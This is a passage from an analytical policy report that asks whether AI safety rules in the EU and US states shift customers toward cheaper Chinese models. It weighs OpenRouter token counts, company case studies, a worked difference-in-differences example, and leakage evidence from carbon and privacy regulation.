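The November count covers only the nine most used models, and the earlier two counts probably do as well, which would explain why more than a third of the tokens belong to neither country. Counting this way makes the weekly changes unreliable. In the October week, Chinese models gained about 29 trillion tokens, while the whole platform gained only 6 trillion. Models entering or leaving the count probably account for much of the Chinese gain. A model's nationality can also be unclear. In late September, a model called Space Bunny Alpha reached third place with almost 14 trillion tokens, and nobody had confirmed who made it (陈, 2026, *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung*).

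The spring figures were even less stable. Chinese models processed 12.96 trillion tokens in the week to 5 April and only 4.37 trillion three weeks later, according to research by the brokerage Jefferies reported in New Kerala's *China's Open-Source AI Models Surge, Europe Faces Iran Fallout*. Global Times and The Decoder both cite CNBC for the Chinese share in February, but Global Times gives 6% to 13% and The Decoder gives more than 30%.

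### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter does not count requests that customers send directly to a developer, or use through cloud platforms, company servers and consumer apps. Leaving out direct sales makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. According to Journal du Net, OpenAI has never led the ranking because its customers mostly buy from OpenAI itself. Leaving out company servers makes Chinese models look less popular, since a business that runs Qwen on its own machines never appears in the data. Uren (2026) notes the House committees' warning that figures from routing services could "drastically understate" Chinese use.

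By contrast, a German survey found little use of Chinese models. The industry association Bitkom asked 603 companies about AI, and among those that use it, 2% used DeepSeek and 1% used Qwen, according to etailment's *Deepseek* (2026). OpenAI's share was 76%, up from 70% a year earlier. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) concludes that American providers are extending their lead. Yet Chinese models processed 61% of Germany's OpenRouter tokens in July and August, according to a study for the Friedrich Naumann Foundation that Moneycab's *Chinas KIs überrollen Deutschland und Europa* summarises.

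Both figures can be right because Bitkom counted companies and OpenRouter counts tokens. In Bitkom's survey, an insurer with a few ChatGPT subscriptions counts the same as a start-up that runs AI agents all day. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who compare prices. Some companies in the survey may also use a Chinese model without knowing it, as Cursor's customers did before an outside developer identified the model Composer 2 was built on.

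Anthropic has about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending (Fortune, 2026), so its customers pay about seven times as much per token as everyone else on the platform. In software writing, the largest category of spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026) in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. Both of 陈's articles appeared on a Chinese state website, which had little reason to play down a Chinese lead.

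Closed American laboratories also kept growing. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and press reports put it above $40 billion by August 2026. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. If customers were leaving these companies for Chinese rivals, new business more than replaced them. Many of the tokens processed by cheaper models may be for work that nobody would have paid Anthropic's prices to do. Still, the laboratories might have grown faster without cheap competition, so their growth does not rule out lost business.

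### The reasons companies gave

The House committees examined three American companies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes their use of Chinese AI.

| Company | What it does with Chinese models | What it pays the Chinese developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 customer conversations and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Nothing |
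| DoorDash | Has put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, meaning at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs each | Nothing |
| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Not stated |

All three told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. None seems to have mentioned safety rules. Airbnb said that closed models offered it "limited flexibility", while it could fully adapt open ones to its needs. In their July letter to DoorDash, the committees gave similar reasons for American companies in general, including lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

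NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Lindy, a San Francisco start-up that makes AI assistants, moved all its traffic from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said Anthropic had cost the company more than its payroll and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper.

The German case is closer to what critics of the AI Act fear. In October Ecosia, a search engine based in Berlin, said it would stop using Mistral, which has signed the EU's code of practice, and consider Qwen, GLM and Kimi. It had replaced OpenAI with Mistral only in May, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*. Its founder, Christian Kroll, complained that Mistral's models were a year behind, its servers were overloaded, its electricity was largely nuclear and its investors were foreign. He also said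 that open models cost half as much, but he did not list regulation among his reasons. Xataka's *Un motor de búsqueda alemán ha rechazado a Mistral* reports that Kroll later described the change as a move to open models wherever they come from, run on servers in Europe. Deutsche Telekom invested in Mistral in November, and Mistral claims more than 125 large clients, including Airbus and HSBC, according to cash.ch's *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an Mistral AI*.

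Buyers' reasons for choosing a developer can't show whether a mandate affected their choice. Customers see the price, the release date and the number of refusals, but not the compliance work that may have affected all three. If Mistral had fallen behind because its engineers were writing compliance documents, Kroll would still have complained about quality. Nothing published suggests that this happened, and Mistral's quality could also be explained by its having far less money and computing power than its American rivals.

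### Whether the rules caused any of it

Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens passed 30% five weeks after SB 53 took effect in California. The law is an unlikely cause, because it mainly requires large laboratories to publish documents and report incidents. Journal du Net points instead to a wave of strong, cheap Chinese releases.

Comparing regions gives some further evidence. If the AI Act were pushing customers towards Chinese models, those models should have a higher share in the EU than in the United States. The Naumann study put their share at 58% of EU tokens in July and August, up from about 15% a year earlier. In the United States, open-weight models received 60% of tokens in August, and Uren says that most of these models were Chinese. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* attributes the whole 60% to Chinese models. Either way,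 the two regions look similar. But if an American laboratory complies with the AI Act once for all its customers, the cost is the same in both regions, and this comparison would not detect its effect.

The best evidence that government action can move customers comes from a Commerce Department licensing order, not a safety mandate. The order made Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days from 12 June. *The Undercut*, an AI Central newsletter article, claims that American companies' use of Chinese models surged during that time and did not fall back, but it gives no figure for the surge. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the new model may account for some of the surge.

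### A before-and-after test

An official could do better by comparing sales before and after a duty began, then subtracting the change in a similar market that the duty did not affect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both markets would have followed the same trend without the duty. Four dates could be used for such a test.

| Date | What began | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
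| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | Customers elsewhere who buy the same models | The Commission could not yet fine anyone |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 | American developers below the size thresholds | Very few developers, so one release can decide the result |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine | Customers elsewhere who buy the same models | No fines yet, and developers may comply worldwide |
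| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | American developers below the size thresholds | The largest developers already follow SB 53 |

The EU comparison works if developers charge Europeans more, release models to them later or leave out features. Illinois's audit duty, which starts in January 2028, may be a better test of cost than the RAISE Act because no other American state requires audits.

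The official also has to decide what to measure. Spending shows how much business regulated developers lose, while tokens show how much work has moved to models outside the rules. The two can give very different results for the same customers.

Other changes would have to be removed from the comparison:

- New models, such as DeepSeek V4 in late April and GLM-5.2 in June.
- Price changes and free offers. Sinolytics, a consultancy, links free versions of Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron to a rise of about 150% in weekly tokens. Journal du Net calculates that free Chinese models account for only about 10% of traffic over a longer period.
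- New billing. Some American companies switched from flat subscriptions to charging per token, and Amazon, Walmart and others put limits on their staff's AI use or pushed them towards cheaper models, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*.
- New users. OpenRouter's monthly volume grew almost 18-fold in the 11 months to August, so its customers in August were largely different from those of the year before.

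In an invented example, customers in the EU spend $1 billion a month on AI before a rule begins, and customers in a comparison region spend the same amount.

| Monthly spending in $ million | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, regulated developers | 800 | 840 | +40 |
| EU, unregulated developers | 200 | 382 | +182 |
| Comparison region, regulated developers | 800 | 880 | +80 |
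| Comparison region, unregulated developers | 200 | 370 | +170 |

Looking at the EU alone, an official might blame the rule for the whole $182 million that unregulated developers gained. But they gained $170 million where there was no rule, so only $12 million counts. Regulated developers grew by $40 million in the EU and $80 million elsewhere, so the rule cost them $40 million:

leakage = (182 − 170) / (80 − 40) = 12 / 40 = 30%

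Customers saved the other $28 million or spent it on other things. If regulated developers charge $10 per million tokens and unregulated ones charge $4, then regulated developers lost 4 trillion tokens of sales and unregulated ones gained 3 trillion, so leakage measured in tokens is 75%. That 60% discount is at the low end of the range an OpenRouter employee gave CNBC.

The result is fragile because the $12 million is only 3% of what unregulated developers sold in the EU after the rule. A single popular release that did slightly better in Europe than elsewhere could account for all of it. Nobody can currently run this test on AI with public data. OpenRouter's rankings do not follow the same customers over time, and they omit direct sales, which probably bring in most of OpenAI's business revenue. The AI Office could ask large providers and cloud companies for monthly spending by country,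 starting well before the Commission's first fine.

### How much leaked under carbon and privacy rules

Climate policy has the longest record of leakage estimates. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 studies, most of which simulated a climate policy in a model of the world economy. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14% that fell to 6% with a border charge.

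Studies of real trade have often found less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had shifted emissions abroad. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, found that accepting binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol increased a country's imports of carbon embodied in goods from countries without such targets by about 8%. The European result may understate the leakage that would occur if factories had to pay for all their emission permits, because they received many for free and so avoided much of the cost.

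AI could lose more business to suppliers outside the rules than steel does, because AI customers can switch suppliers so easily. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. But customers probably have much less reason to leave if compliance adds only a couple of cents in costs per dollar of sales.

The GDPR is a closer parallel to the AI Act. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies by how much they depended on European customers. Exposure to the GDPR reduced profits by about 8% and sales by about 2%, and small technology companies suffered more than the largest ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that after the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by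 half.

Large companies seem to have gained relative to small ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors, and the market was 17% more concentrated because sites tended to keep suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018. None of these researchers measured how much business went to companies that ignored the law, which is the kind of leakage that would benefit DeepSeek in Europe. But their results suggest that a mandate may hurt a small European laboratory more than it hurts OpenAI.

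Foreign companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found that after the GDPR even websites outside the EU with no European audience shared less data with other companies. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook, by contrast, moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms to its American ones in 2018. Some American newspapers blocked European readers.

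Published weights are an unusual case because everyone downloads the same file. If Zhipu filtered weapons research out of its training data to comply with EU rules, users in Brazil would get the filtered model too.

### The argument that mandates hand the market to China

President Trump has twice cancelled the signing of an executive order whose draft allowed up to 90 days of government review before a model's release. According to AI Central, he said he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead. Spelled out, the argument against such rules has five premises:

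1. A mandate makes American models more expensive, later or less useful.
2. Chinese developers do not bear similar duties.
3. Customers respond by switching to Chinese models.
4. Switching strengthens Chinese developers or makes customers dependent on them.
5. That harm outweighs the mandate's safety benefit.

The claim about American models is strongest when a rule causes delay, since ninety days could use up most of a four-month lead, but it is weak for a requirement to publish a safety framework. The claim about Chinese duties is mostly true in the United States, where no released Chinese model appears to cross the thresholds, but Beijing's draft export rules could change that.

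Customers do switch developers, but in the known cases they saved half or more, so those cases don't show whether customers would switch over a mandate that adds 2% to the price. DeepSeek substantially raised its API prices in mid-August and still led OpenRouter in October, according to Global Times. That suggests many customers tolerate a moderate increase, although DeepSeek was also releasing better models during those months.

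Airbnb, one of the House committees' own cases, handles tens of thousands of conversations a day with Qwen and has paid Alibaba nothing, which weakens the idea that switching strengthens Chinese developers. Yicai Global describes turning traffic into revenue as a challenge for these developers. Dependence may be the more serious worry. Valentin Weber, a co-author of the Naumann study, warns that companies building on Chinese models expose themselves to decisions made in Beijing. With weights they have already downloaded, they risk only missing later versions. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

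The argument also assumes that American laboratories would keep these customers without a mandate. Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about a tenth to more than half even though Congress passed no mandate. Repealing SB 53 would not have made Claude as cheap as DeepSeek. A mandate could still add to a shift that began for other reasons, and a laboratory already losing customers on price may find the extra cost harder to bear.

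Defenders of mandates reply that the duties cost little compared with salaries and computing. That is probably right for documentation and incident reports, but the comparison leaves out waiting time and the products a company cannot sell.

Another reply is that buyers may pay for assurance. German companies told Bitkom they avoid Chinese AI because of data protection and cybersecurity, and Deutsche Telekom sells Mistral's models partly on trust and control over data. But these buyers want to know where their data goes, and Airbnb solved that problem by running Qwen on servers in the United States. Few customers ask whether a model could help build a weapon. Mistral signed the code of practice, yet none of the companies Bitkom surveyed reported using its models. Buyers may also get some publicly funded assurance, since the EU's Joint Research Centre and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are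 testing Chinese open-weight models on their own initiative, according to LB.ua.

The strongest argument for a mandate that misses some competitors is that the leading developers still make the riskiest models, as AISI's hacking tests and the break-in at Hugging Face suggest. A rule that covers only the leaders therefore covers new dangerous abilities when they first appear. Leaked AI activity also varies in how harmful it is, whereas every tonne of carbon does the same harm. If a company moves its call summaries from Claude to Qwen, the risk of a catastrophe hardly changes, so 75% leakage, measured in tokens, might reduce safety very little.

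This defence weakens as the capability lag shortens, and GLM-5.3 may already have shortened it for some hacking skills. The few users who want those skills for an attack are the most likely to choose a model without safeguards, whatever the average customer does.
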